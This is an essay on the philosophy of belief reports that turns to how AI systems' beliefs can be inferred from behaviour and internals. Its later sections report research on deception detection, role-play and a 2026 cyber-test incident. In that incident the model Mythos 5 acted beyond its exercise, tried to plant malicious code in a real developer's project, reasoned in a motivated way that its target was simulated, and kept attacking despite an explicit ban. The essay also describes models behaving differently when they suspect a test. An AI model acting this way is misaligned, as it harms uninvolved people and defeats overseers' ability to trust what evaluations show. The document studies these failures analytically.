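Pat dials a number, not a concept, so the report of his dialling would use small letters:

(4) dialled(pat, telephone mike)

Lines 3 and 4 imply that he dialled telephone mary. To derive "true Know(Pat, Telephone Mary)" from line 1 in the same way, we would need the identity Telephone Mary = Telephone Mike, which we don't have because these are two concepts of one number. Identity Elimination, the rule that seemed to fail for Oedipus, therefore holds everywhere in McCarthy's language.

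Pat could work out Mary's number if he also knew that it was the same as Mike's. Writing K for knowing *that* something is so:

(5) true K(Pat, Equal(Telephone Mary, Telephone Mike))

Even then, the program needs axioms about how people put together the things they know.

McCarthy also defines what it is to know a number:

true Know(P, X) ≡ ∃a. true K(P, Equal(X, Concept1 a))

Concept1 maps a number to a standard concept of it, such as its digits. Pat knows Mike's number if there are digits such that Pat knows that Mike's number is those digits. Knowing only that it is the same as Mary's is not enough. The definition works because digits are a standard way of thinking of a telephone number. McCarthy admits that it is not obvious how to treat knowing a person, and people have no comparable standard concept.

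The same functions can express a de re report. McCarthy's example concerns the astronomer Johannes Kepler and composite numbers, which are products of smaller whole numbers:

true Knew(Kepler, Composite Number Planets)

true Knew(Kepler, Composite Concept1 denot Number Planets)

The second formula is best read from the right. Take the concept of the number of planets, find the number it denotes, which was nine when McCarthy wrote, and take the standard concept of nine. Kepler certainly knew that nine is composite, so the second formula is true. McCarthy counts the first as false. (Kepler thought that there were six planets. Six is composite too, so he was right by luck.)

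For Ralph, McCarthy uses two concepts that both denote Ortcutt, one from the brown-hat sightings and one from the beach. Ralph believes that the first is of a spy and that the second is not. To say simply that Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy, we need a function that selects one of these concepts. The statement is true if the function selects the first and false if it selects the second. We could instead require Ralph to hold the belief under every concept he has acquired by meeting Ortcutt. Then he neither believes that Ortcutt is a spy nor believes that he isn't. Kaplan needed vividness to decide which names counted, whereas here the programmer decides by choosing a function. McCarthy grants that this is rather tenuous as an analysis of the English sentence, but he thinks the notation is adequate for predicting what Ralph will do.

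The theory's purpose was prediction and planning. For example, a program that has to telephone someone must work out who knows the number. McCarthy reports a proof of about fifteen steps that if Pat knows Mike's number and wants Joe to know it, Joe will know it.

### Which Mike?

A program may contain the line "denot Mike = mike", but inside the computer "mike" is another symbol. The formulas connect concepts with things on paper, though only the programmer means a certain man by "mike". If she has two friends called Mike, no axiom about knowledge will show which one she meant.

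McCarthy thought that a large enough body of beliefs would nearly determine how it should be interpreted. He compared this to cryptography, where a short message in cipher may have several possible solutions but a long one usually has only one that makes sense. He considered it extremely unlikely that anyone could find a second interpretation of a person's whole memory that also predicted what the person would do.

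But even a long text can be reread with its names standing for different people, as Dennett had noted. A thousand sentences about Mike would fit his double on Twin Earth equally well. McCarthy conceded in 1980 that changing the proper names in a text would give another workable reading, and that what a name refers to might remain open if it occurs only once.

### Tom's memory

When Tom learns that somebody has moved him from one Shakey's to another, he gets his bearings at once. McCarthy's notes on *The Intentional Stance* use this case as a test of how a memory should be designed. Tom seems to need only one new fact, so the designer should choose a language for the memory in which adding that fact requires revising as few sentences as possible.

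A memory with a single name for the restaurant does badly. If Tom has thirty sentences about "this restaurant", he must go through all of them and decide which branch each one concerns. Suppose instead that he has two names, p₁ for the restaurant he walked into at seven and p₂ for the one he is in now:

1. p₁ = p₂.
2. The waiter with the moustache works at p₁.
3. My jacket is hanging at p₁.
4. There is a candle on my table at p₂.

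As long as Tom accepts sentence 1, he will look for his jacket by the door of p₂. When he hears about the move, he deletes sentence 1 and keeps the others. McCarthy had suggested in 1980 that a program could get such a sentence by assuming that a name used in two places stands for one thing, unless it has information to the contrary. Logicians call this kind of reasoning nonmonotonic, because new information can remove conclusions as well as add them.

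But Tom must then have kept two names for what he took to be one place. His opinion that the restaurant makes good pizza is still a problem, because he based it on one pizza from each branch. He can divide the opinion between the branches only if he stored the evidence with it. A designer can provide for this, but probably not for every mistake of identity that Tom might make.

McCarthy did not think a good design also had to settle which restaurant Tom had in mind before he learned of the move. He compared this to asking how a flip-flop, a circuit that stores a single bit, will behave when it is used outside its design rules. The manufacturer guarantees the circuit's behaviour only if, among other things, exactly one of its two data inputs is on when the clock signal arrives. If both are on, even two circuits of the same type may behave differently. Drugging a man and moving him to an identical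 restaurant likewise breaks the "design rules" under which we say what people's words refer to.

McCarthy had already made the point more generally in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979). He wrote that concepts such as belief have a meaning only within approximate theories, and that people who insist on applying them in every imaginable situation may wrongly conclude that they are meaningless. Dennett also thinks that there is no further fact about what Tom had in mind. McCarthy's explanation has the advantage of casting no doubt on ordinary cases. But people mistake twins for one person, and one person for two, without being drugged, so these design rules fail more often than would be acceptable in a manufactured product.

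### Networks of concepts

Maida and Shapiro (1982), in *Intensional Concepts in Propositional Semantic Networks*, reused the telephone example but dropped McCarthy's terms for things. A semantic network is a set of nodes joined by labelled arrows. In theirs, every node stands for a concept or a proposition, never for a man or a number, because the network models what a thinker believes, not the world. Where McCarthy has a term for the number, they have a second concept, that of the number itself. To record that Mike's number is the same as Mary's, the system adds a node for the proposition that the concepts "Mike's number" and "Mary's number" have the same extension.

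In ordinary logic, exchanging names is allowed and belief reports seem to be exceptions. In this network, opacity is normal. What the system knows about one node never carries over to another without a rule, such as this one:

If relation *r* is transparent and *a* stands in *r* to *x*, then *a* stands in *r* to every *y* with the same extension as *x*.

The system also needs to be told that dialling is transparent and knowing is not. Suppose that Pat knows Mike's number, Ed dials it, and Tony correctly believes that Mike's number is the same as Mary's. The system should conclude that Ed dials Mary's number, but not that Pat knows Mary's number or that Tony knows either number. If it later learns that Tony knows one of them, it should conclude that he knows the other.

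Some researchers proposed merging two nodes that stand for the same thing, because keeping both looks wasteful. The psychologist John Anderson had evidence that people do something similar, copying what they know to the better established node and gradually ceasing to use the other. But a system that has merged the nodes can't store the fact that Pete doesn't know the two numbers are the same unless it first splits the node again. Maida and Shapiro predict that people who learned of the shared number by hearing that Mike and Mary live together will find the sentence about Pete harder to understand, because they never had two nodes. They suggest that teachers have the same trouble recognising what a student fails to see.

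They acknowledge a fault in the network. If someone asks whether Pat knows that Ed dials Mike's number, the system answers yes, even though nobody has told Pat anything about Ed. This happens because the network doesn't separate what makes a node the concept of Mike's number from everything else that is true of it.

If all the nodes are concepts, something else must connect them with the world. Maida and Shapiro imagine a robot with a camera and mechanical arms. It recognises an object because the object regularly triggers a certain perceptual node, which is connected to a concept. They add that the robot could be fooled. A lookalike would trigger the same node, so the node resembles one of Dennett's notional objects. The camera explains how the robot finds something that fits its concept, but not why the concept is of that thing rather than the lookalike.

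### CASSIE and Lucy

Rapaport, Wiebe and Dipert (1987), in *Intensional Knowledge Representation*, gave the name CASSIE to an artificial agent whose mind is a network of this kind. They write the two readings of a report about John and Lucy roughly as follows:

de re: John(m₁) & Lucy(m₂) & Believe(m₁, Rich(m₂))

de dicto: John(m₁) & Believe(m₁, Lucy(m₂)) & Believe(m₁, Rich(m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are CASSIE's concepts. In the de re formula, CASSIE believes that m₂ is named Lucy, while in the de dicto formula CASSIE attributes that belief to John. So even the de re formula relates CASSIE's concept of John to CASSIE's concept of Lucy, not John to Lucy herself, and both concepts could be mistaken.

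Beliefs about oneself caused an instructive bug. To represent "John believes that he himself is rich", the programmers at first used a concept that John takes to be himself:

John(m₁) & Believe(m₁, Ego(m₂)) & Believe(m₁, Rich(m₂))

"Ego(m₂)" means roughly "m₂ is me". If we replace "Believe" with "Know", the rule that whatever anyone knows is true yields Ego(m₂) and Rich(m₂), so CASSIE concludes that CASSIE is rich. The repaired formula is Believe(m₁, Rich(m₁)). But CASSIE then needs a separate node for a man whom John sees reflected in a shop window. Otherwise, the formula will be the same whether or not John recognises himself.

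The user also had to tell CASSIE which reading to adopt, by typing "John believes that Lucy is rich" for de dicto and "John believes of Lucy that she is rich" for de re, though few people talk like that. Wiebe and Rapaport (1986), in *Representing de re and de dicto belief reports in discourse and narrative*, attributed the problem to treating the distinction as one between two kinds of stored belief. CASSIE may be given a de dicto report about John and Lucy, and a few sentences later be told that the woman John has in mind is the mayor. If CASSIE adds this to what it has stored, the result is neither purely de re nor purely de dicto. In their view, the terms apply to a particular utterance of a report. A listener interprets it de dicto if she understands a name or description from the believer's perspective, and de re if she understands it from her own.

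Dennett had reached much the same conclusion by philosophical argument, but Rapaport and colleagues keep one distinction in the representation itself. "Nadia wants a dog like Ross's" can mean that she wants a particular dog or that any dog of that sort would do, and she will behave differently in the two cases. For the second reading, they build a concept from the description alone, without asserting that any dog fits it. This is Quine's distinction between wanting a certain sloop and wanting relief from slooplessness.

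### Awareness of other agents

People who write rules for robots still need to distinguish the two readings. *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness* (Naumov and Pavlova, 2025) gives two example rules about i17-series robots. The first requires an i17 to introduce itself if a security guard becomes aware of its presence. The guard only has to notice the robot, since an introduction would be unnecessary if he already knew what it was. The second requires guards to report any sighting of an i17, and it applies only if the guard knows that he is looking at one.

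Naumov and Pavlova treat awareness as a form of knowledge, and they explain their logic with a story. Ann leaves a museum in Singapore after booking a self-driving taxi. She sees a car in front of the entrance, and a message tells her that the taxi has arrived. The car in front of her is really an unmarked police car, and the taxi is round the corner. As far as Ann knows, the car she can see might be the taxi. The model therefore has two worlds:

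| | World 1 (actual) | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Car at the entrance | police car | taxi |
| Car round the corner | taxi | absent |

The logic has an operator for each kind of awareness, and it counts cars as agents:

- Rφ (de re): some agent has property φ in the actual world, and that same agent is present in every world Ann cannot rule out.
- Dφ (de dicto): every world Ann cannot rule out contains some agent with property φ.

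Ann is de re aware of a police car, because the car at the entrance is in fact a police car and is present in both worlds. She is not de dicto aware of one, because world 2 contains no police car. She is de dicto aware of a taxi, because each world contains one, but not de re aware of one, because the actual taxi is missing from world 2.

Naumov and Pavlova prove that their axioms are sound and complete, meaning that they yield all and only the formulas true in every model of this kind. One axiom is that anyone who is de dicto aware of something knows that she is. The corresponding principle for de re awareness fails, because Ann is de re aware of a police car but has no idea that she is looking at one. If the police sold the car while she stood there, she would lose that awareness without noticing anything, and the loss would be a mere Cambridge change.

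The definition of R depends on *the same* car being in both worlds, and Naumov and Pavlova say openly that they assume such identities as given. Suppose we add a world in which an exact lookalike is parked at the entrance and the police car is somewhere else. Ann can't rule that world out by looking. Since the police car is absent from that world, she is no longer de re aware of the car in front of her, and likewise of hardly anything else she sees. The model's builder has to leave such worlds out and decide which cars in different worlds are the same car. A real taxi would have to rely on its cameras and tracking software to identify cars. If they lost a car behind a lorry and picked up a similar one on the other side, the taxi would go on using the same symbol for a different car.

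## What behaviour shows about an AI system's beliefs

The engineers who write a taxi's tracking software can look up which symbol stands for which car, but nobody writes a language model's beliefs into it that way. A language model is a program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict how a text will continue, and its makers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Users often say things like "It thinks I have the old version of the software", based only on what the model has written or done.

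Suppose an assistant built on such a model books restaurant tables, and its owner says, "It believes that Rosa's closes at nine." She may be making any of four claims:

- Prediction: the report helps to predict what the assistant will do. For example, it won't try to book a table at Rosa's for half past nine.
- Wording: the report describes the restaurant in terms that the assistant itself would use.
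- Representation: something inside the assistant represents that Rosa's closes at nine.
- Reference: that representation refers to the real Rosa's, and not to some other restaurant or to nothing at all.

The claim about prediction can be true when the claim about wording is false. If the assistant identifies the restaurant only as "the Italian place on Mill Street", the owner's report, like the sergeant's remark to Shorty, uses a name that the believer doesn't have but still predicts what the believer will do. We can begin to test prediction and wording by watching what a model does, but representation and reference depend on what is inside the model and how it is connected to the world.

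### One number behind sixteen answers

A woman who thinks that it will probably rain takes an umbrella, refuses an even bet on a dry day and tells her neighbour to bring in the washing. One degree of belief explains all three actions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether language models are predictable in the same way. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

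- Kidney disease. The model reads a profile of a patient from an American health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- Werewolf, a game in which some players secretly have the role of werewolf and the others try to find them out by discussion. The model reads the transcript of a game and judges whether a certain player is a werewolf.
- Social science. The model reads about a survey experiment with two conditions and judges which produced the higher average result.

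For every case, Smolin and Wilder gave the model sixteen separate prompts. One asked for a numerical probability, and two asked the model to choose from five levels of likelihood. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Of those thirteen, one was a plain question, four stated how probable the disease had to be to justify screening, four offered a bet, and four said how much worse it was to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one.

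They matched the last three kinds of decision with some simple arithmetic. Suppose a bet wins *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. For someone whose degree of belief is *p*, the expected gain is:

rp − (1 − p)

This is positive if *p* is greater than 1/(r + 1). A bet that wins two points is worth taking if *p* is above one third, and a bet that wins nineteen is worth taking if *p* is above 5 per cent. The threshold is the same if a missed case is said to be *r* times as bad as a needless test. An agent that maximises expected value would therefore decide the same way in all three versions.

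Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all sixteen answers to a case. For each decision *j*, they assumed:

logit Pr(yes to j) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), where βⱼ > 0

Here logit(*z*) is ln[*z*/(1 − *z*)], which maps the numbers between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. They estimated α and β for each prompt from one set of cases and then inferred *z* for each new case. Because β is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without some such restriction the exercise would be uninformative, since a single number can encode any pattern of answers if the decoding rule is complicated enough.

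To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from a model's three judgements of probability and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by how often the predictions ranked two cases in the right order, which guessing would do half the time. The most capable of the nine models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the best models, the predictions stayed accurate for a type of decision, and even a domain, that had been left out when fitting the formula. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

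The best models also reported their degrees of belief well. The probability such a model stated achieved, on its own, over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive success of all its other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to say yes to an equivalent decision about screening. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models have degrees of belief, but do not hold them directly as probabilities. Similarly, a person may sincerely call something probable and still refuse to bet on it.

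### Which patient?

These results are good evidence for the claim about prediction, at least on questions the experimenters framed. Smolin and Wilder chose what the model would be uncertain about, and all sixteen prompts used much the same terms for it. They did not test the claim about wording.

One patient in the prompts is a seventy-year-old man who doesn't smoke and reports no diabetes or high blood pressure. He is a real person, but to the model he is only whoever fits this profile. If another man in the survey had the same profile, the prompts about the two men would be identical. The number *z* might be the model's degree of belief that this man has kidney disease, its estimate of how many such men have it, or its guess at what a doctor would find. We can't tell which from the sixteen prompts, because all three would lead to the same decisions.

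In the Werewolf example, the prompts ask about a player called Jamie, who is also the last to speak in each round. To find out which description the model was using, an experimenter would have to put it in Ralph's position. She could write a transcript in which Jamie also sends an anonymous note and the model cannot work out who wrote it. If the model then gave a probability of 20 per cent that Jamie was a werewolf and 80 per cent that the note's writer was, there would be two values of *z* for one player. "The model believes that Jamie is probably a werewolf" would be false if read as opaque, but one could still say that the model believes it *of* Jamie, as Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy. Smolin and Wilder's method could measure both numbers, but they had no reason to set up such a case because they wanted to know whether a model's answers were consistent with one another.

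### A risk calculator

Interpretationists such as Dennett hold that belief consists in predictive success of this kind. Smolin and Wilder start from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's version of the view. An interpretationist will be impressed that one number, constrained by ideas from decision theory, predicts new kinds of answer on new subjects. She will not worry much about the weaker models' inconsistency, because people also change their choices when someone rephrases a question, and people's degrees of belief also break the rules of probability.

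She can also point to a further check by Smolin and Wilder. If a model's decisions used information about a patient that *z* left out, then among patients with the same *z*, those it selected for screening would be ill more or less often than the rest. Smolin and Wilder found very little such difference for capable models.

A sceptic can reply with the example of a pocket calculator for kidney disease. A nurse enters a patient's age, weight and blood pressure, and the device works out a percentage. A programmer could easily add a few lines of code that compare the percentage with any threshold, bet or cost. This calculator would do almost perfectly on the kidney questions, but few people would say that it believed anything about the patient. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the results are evidence of belief.

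The sceptic may add that a language model learns from text written by people, who mostly do have beliefs. A good imitation of a sensible forecaster should give answers that fit together, whether or not the imitator believes them. On this view, the results show that newer models are better imitators. Some sceptics would be satisfied only by evidence of an internal state with the right content, which would have to come from research on what happens inside models.

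An interpretationist can treat the calculator as Dennett treated the lectern, since its formula already predicts everything it will do. The calculator is also useful only for kidneys. Nobody can predict a language model by working through its billions of internal numbers. The sceptic will find it odd that whether a thing has beliefs should depend on how hard it is to predict in other ways. But the interpretationist can reply that the breadth of the model's abilities matters more than our ignorance of how it works, and that a complete account of its workings would not change the pattern in its decisions.

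Readers can ignore this dispute if they only want to know whether a model will recommend a test, but it is harder to ignore if they want to know whether a model is lying.

### Lies and parts

To lie is to say what one believes to be false, so identifying a lie requires some idea of what the speaker believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this is a serious obstacle to building tools that detect deception. Testing such a tool requires examples in which a model is definitely trying to give someone a false belief for a purpose, and they think researchers don't yet have enough. They explicitly adopt Dennett's approach and are not sceptics about belief.

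Some behaviour that misleads people involves no belief about them. A dog may whine at the door because it has learned that whining gets it into the garden, not because it wants its owner to think it needs the toilet. One test is whether it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly no longer fooled. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may just be reacting to the name.

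Role-play also makes it harder to tell what a model believes from what it says. One prompt in a widely used honesty test, MASK, casts the model as a secret agent guarding classified documents. There has been a security incident, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, and also described how the guard snapped to attention with adrenaline in his veins. MASK counts this as dishonest, but the description suggests that Gemini was writing a scene, in which case it was no more lying than an actor speaking his lines. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the sender of such a prompt probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher.

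They compared this with simply telling Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. After a MASK scene, the message "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" almost always led Gemini to give its real identity. After Gemini was told it was Qwen, it was very hard to get it to stop saying so. Telling it "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues think the plain statement probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was a mistake and not a lie.

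That is plausible, but an obedient model might behave the same way without holding the belief. Telling a model to pretend gives it a pretence that it can later stop, but telling it flatly that it is Qwen does not. The difference resembles that between the three-year-old and the father who talk about Santa Claus. They use the same sentences, and we tell them apart by what each would do if somebody said the game was over. This test works less well on an agent that treats almost anything it reads as a possible instruction.

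Smith and colleagues also explain why such questions are easier to settle for animals. An agent's beliefs, desires and actions are connected, so we can often work out one from the other two. We know roughly what a fox wants, so when it digs under a henhouse, we can infer that it believes there are hens inside. But researchers disagree about what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so they have to infer both its beliefs and its desires from the same behaviour.

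In conversation, a model can do little except produce more sentences. If a woman says that a bridge is safe but always walks the long way round to avoid it, we have reason to doubt that she believes it. When a model contradicts itself, it isn't clear which of its two statements should count as the action that reveals what it believes. Smolin and Wilder's results have the same limitation, because their "decisions" were also answers to multiple-choice questions and didn't lead to any patient having a blood test.

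Even good evidence about behaviour may leave the exact wording of a belief open, as with Dennett's restaurant order. Smith and colleagues describe someone who says she left her keycard at home but may have no definite belief about where in her home it is. The booking assistant's owner may likewise find that nothing settles whether the assistant believes that Rosa's closes at nine or that Rosa's kitchen does.

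### Model, persona or conversation

While Gemini was telling one user that it was Qwen, it was no doubt telling thousands of others that it was Gemini, so it would be misleading to say without qualification that Gemini believed it was Qwen. Smolin and Wilder mention three candidates that philosophers have discussed for what holds the belief. One is the model itself, the fixed set of numbers that training produces. Another is an instance, the model together with the text of one conversation. The third is a persona, such as the helpful assistant or the secret agent, which the model may take on in many conversations.

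Smolin and Wilder ran an experiment on the difference between a model and its instances. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reason in writing about 30 cases in each domain, starting afresh five times per case. They then took five separate probability estimates from each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Two instances starting from the same transcript might therefore reason their way to different conclusions about whether to suspect Jamie.

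Smolin and Wilder could still predict one instance's decisions fairly well from the probabilities another instance had given, though usually not as well as from its own. A report about the model's beliefs is therefore a reasonable guide to what an instance will do if it hasn't yet thought about the question, but a worse guide if it has.

A person who thinks a question over might also have reached a different belief on another day, but she does it once, and we can ask her what she concluded. We can run a model on the same question twenty times from the same starting point and get several conclusions, none of which replaces the others.

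This also affects Dennett's method for describing a notional world, which begins by holding the agent's internal constitution fixed. With a language model, the theorist has to decide whether the text of the conversation is part of the agent or part of its surroundings. If it is part of the agent, each conversation has its own notional world, and in one of them the speaker is Qwen. If it is part of the surroundings, there is one agent, which is disposed to say that it is Qwen when told so. Both descriptions fit the behaviour. The first is more useful for predicting the next reply in a conversation, and the second for deciding whether to use the model.

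### A developer mistaken for part of a test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, on a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, its usual cyber safeguards were off, and in nine of 43 runs it took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, an attempt to get malicious code into a software project maintained by a real developer with no connection to the exercise. The attempt failed and did no real-world harm.

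The evidence is mixed on what Mythos 5 took this developer to be. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the model judged it likely that GitHub, the website where developers share such projects, was "genuinely real". But the model also called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the organisers had invented them. In August, the institute did not yet know how far the model "believed it was in a fictional test scenario", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

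To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident without an internet connection. During a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and changed "personas" to "people". They then made as many as sixteen further edits indicating that the developer was real and unrelated to the exercise. From each version, they either let the model continue its task, with another program inventing the results of its actions, or interrupted it to ask about the developer.

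After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued with the task, it attacked as often as before. With all sixteen edits, it attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The replay rules out the most innocent explanation, that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked the information that its target was a real outsider. It also counts against the idea that the word "persona" caused the attack, since the model still attacked when that word was removed. The replay comes closer than Smolin and Wilder's experiment to testing the claim about wording, because it showed what the model did when the text described the target differently.

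At least three explanations remain. Mythos 5 may have kept treating the developer as a character in the exercise while it worked, whatever it said when asked. It may have believed the developer was real but cared more about finishing the task. Or it may have had no view until asked, like the woman who crossed the footbridge every day. In many of the runs where it attacked, its written reasoning never mentioned harm to real people. The effect of the express ban shows that it took some account of the summary, but an agent might obey a ban under any of the three explanations.

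In the main comparison, one instance said that a real person would be harmed and a different instance attacked, in separate conversations that started from the same summary. Järviniemi and colleagues came closer to questioning the attacker itself in another experiment, where they asked about the developer after every turn of the runs with all sixteen edits. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 answered more and more often that the developer was simulated, though it had seen little to justify this. Another model reviewed the evidence and judged that in 18 of the 25 runs the new information pointed towards the developer being real.

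This supports the first explanation, at least for the later stages of an attack, but it also makes the belief a poor explanation of why the attack continued. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for the belief. It inferred from the developer's use of an AI coding assistant that the developer was an AI, and it sometimes took dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although the year was 2026. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers recorded favoured the conclusion that would make the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect, on evidence they admit is indirect, that training had rewarded conclusions that let a model complete its task. If they are right, Mythos 5 came to describe the developer as simulated partly because it was attacking.

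The results also depended on which question the researchers asked. Several other models kept attacking after the same edits, although they said that a real person would be harmed. When the researchers asked instead whether the developer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Quine's distinction may explain some of this. A model could, without contradiction, expect that *someone* real would be harmed, perhaps a user of the software, and still believe the developer was invented. The two questions may therefore measure different beliefs.

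The developer needs only the transparent report, which is that Mythos 5 was attacking a real person, whatever it took that person to be. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes its surroundings as simulated. They add that models sometimes reason this way during real use, and did so in 0.76 per cent of the internal traffic that OpenAI examined.

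Good behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never continued the attack in the replay. In a separate set of 100 invented scenarios, it never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, while Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct. Opus 5.5 may have held back because it believed the target was a real person, or because it believed it was being tested. Both explanations fit what it did, but they predict different behaviour if it stops suspecting a test.

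## What internal representations show, and whether they refer

Opus 5.5's behaviour doesn't show whether it believed the developer was real or suspected a test. But the two beliefs would presumably differ somewhere inside the model, and its makers can record every number it computes, which nobody can do for a person.

### A log of a system's attitudes

Interpretability research tries to explain what AI systems do in terms people can understand, often by examining their internals. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that this research should aim to find a system's propositional attitudes. The most ambitious result would be a thought log, a running list of what the system believes, wants and supposes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal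 of making that move.

No log of beliefs could be complete, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests listing only the attitudes that are active at the time. In a neural network, these would be in the activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Its standing beliefs would be in the weights, which are fixed once training ends.

The project resembles a problem David Lewis posed in 1974, which was to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, given all the physical facts about him. Dennett tried to answer such questions from behaviour, whereas Lewis also allowed facts about what is inside Karl. We will never have all the physical facts about Karl, but engineers have nearly all the corresponding facts about an AI system.

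So far, researchers have had more success finding concepts than propositions. In 2024 a team trained a second network to re-describe the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, using 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time. One of these units responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When the team amplified it, Claude kept talking about the bridge. But we can't tell from an active concept of the bridge what the model takes to be true of the bridge. In Chalmers's example, the concepts *kill* and *humans* might both be active in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans".

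Finding that a system represents a whole proposition would still not show that the system believes it. If the restaurant-booking assistant represents the proposition that Rosa's closes at nine, it might believe this, be supposing it for the sake of argument, or be keeping track of what a confused customer believes. It also matters a great deal whether a system that represents an earthquake believes that one has happened or aims to cause one.

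Dennett might object that such a log, like the restaurant order, would be more definite than the states it describes. Chalmers partly avoids this by broadening what counts as a propositional attitude. A mouse's internal map of its surroundings isn't built like a sentence, but it can be right or wrong, and we can describe its content as a spatial layout or a set of possible worlds. He counts the mouse as having a "generalized" attitude to that content. He even includes a thermostat, whether or not it has a mind, since it represents the current temperature and has another temperature as its goal.

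This answers Dennett's objection to inner sentences, since Chalmers doesn't require any. It helps less with the entries in the log, because a map represents thousands of things at once and somebody has to decide which to write down. Two competent theorists might produce different logs from the same network, just as they might write different "novels" about the same frog.

Each entry is also a belief report, with the usual problem of whose words to use. Lewis wanted to know Karl's beliefs both as Karl would express them and as we would. In Ralph's case, the first version would say that the man in the brown hat is a spy, while ours might say that Ortcutt is. We couldn't get our version just by looking inside Ralph. Chalmers suggests either giving the theorist information about the system's surroundings or logging only narrow content, with "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water".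 A log of narrow content would be close to a description of a notional world.

### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations. Suppose she wants to know whether a model represents Rosa's as being open:

1. She collects several thousand texts, in half of which Rosa's is open and in half of which it is closed.
2. She runs the model on each text and records the activations at one place in the network as a list of numbers, h.
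3. She finds weights w and a constant b for which the formula below gives a high value when Rosa's is open and a low one when it is closed.
4. She tests the formula on new texts.

Pr(open given h) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. If the formula works on new texts, the activations contain information about whether Rosa's is open that a weighted sum can extract.

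Chalmers describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes on a network trained to play the board game Othello. The probes could decode the positions of the pieces, such as whether there was a black piece on square e4, from the network's activations. Other researchers have combined probes to find whole propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy. One probe detects names in a text, another detects countries, and a third matches the names with the countries.

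But a system can contain information that it doesn't use. A tree's rings contain information about its age, though nothing in the tree uses that information. So philosophers who try to explain representation often consider both what a state correlates with and what it causes. A probe measures only the correlation. To find out whether the Othello network used the information, researchers changed its activations from the pattern for a black piece on e4 to the pattern for a white one. The network then produced moves that suited a white piece there.

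Even with both kinds of evidence, the researcher labels the state herself. She sorted her texts by whether Rosa's was open, but whenever it was open, the text presumably also implied that it was. Her formula may be detecting "Rosa's is open" or "this text implies that Rosa's is open". To separate the two, she needs cases where they differ, such as an out-of-date listing, and she has to know the truth about each case herself. Knowing the truth is easy in Othello but hard for most subjects people ask AI systems about.

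The probe also doesn't identify the object. Suppose there is a Rosa's in Leeds and another in York, and the model reads identical listings for them. Its activations will be the same in both cases, and so will the probe's result. Similarly, if two pairs of friends in different cities play the same moves, the Othello network will have the same activations for both games. The activations show that there is a black piece on e4, but not whose board it is on.

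### Anna's cup

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how a model distinguishes what a character believes from what is true. In their main example, Anna believes that a cup is blue, but it is red. A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". They ran their main experiments on Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and repeated them on a Mistral model and an OLMo-2 model. They also varied the order of the sentences so that a model couldn't succeed by repeating the last colour mentioned.

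To find what controlled the colour in the answer, they ran a model on a second text with a different colour and copied a small part of its activations into the first run. Let h be the activations in the first run and d those in the second. Let P pick out the part of a list of activations that lies along a few chosen directions. The altered activations are then:

h′ = h − Ph + Pd

The rest of h stays the same. An automatic search finds the directions along which swapping best changes the answer to the colour given in the second text. Swapping along random directions had almost no effect.

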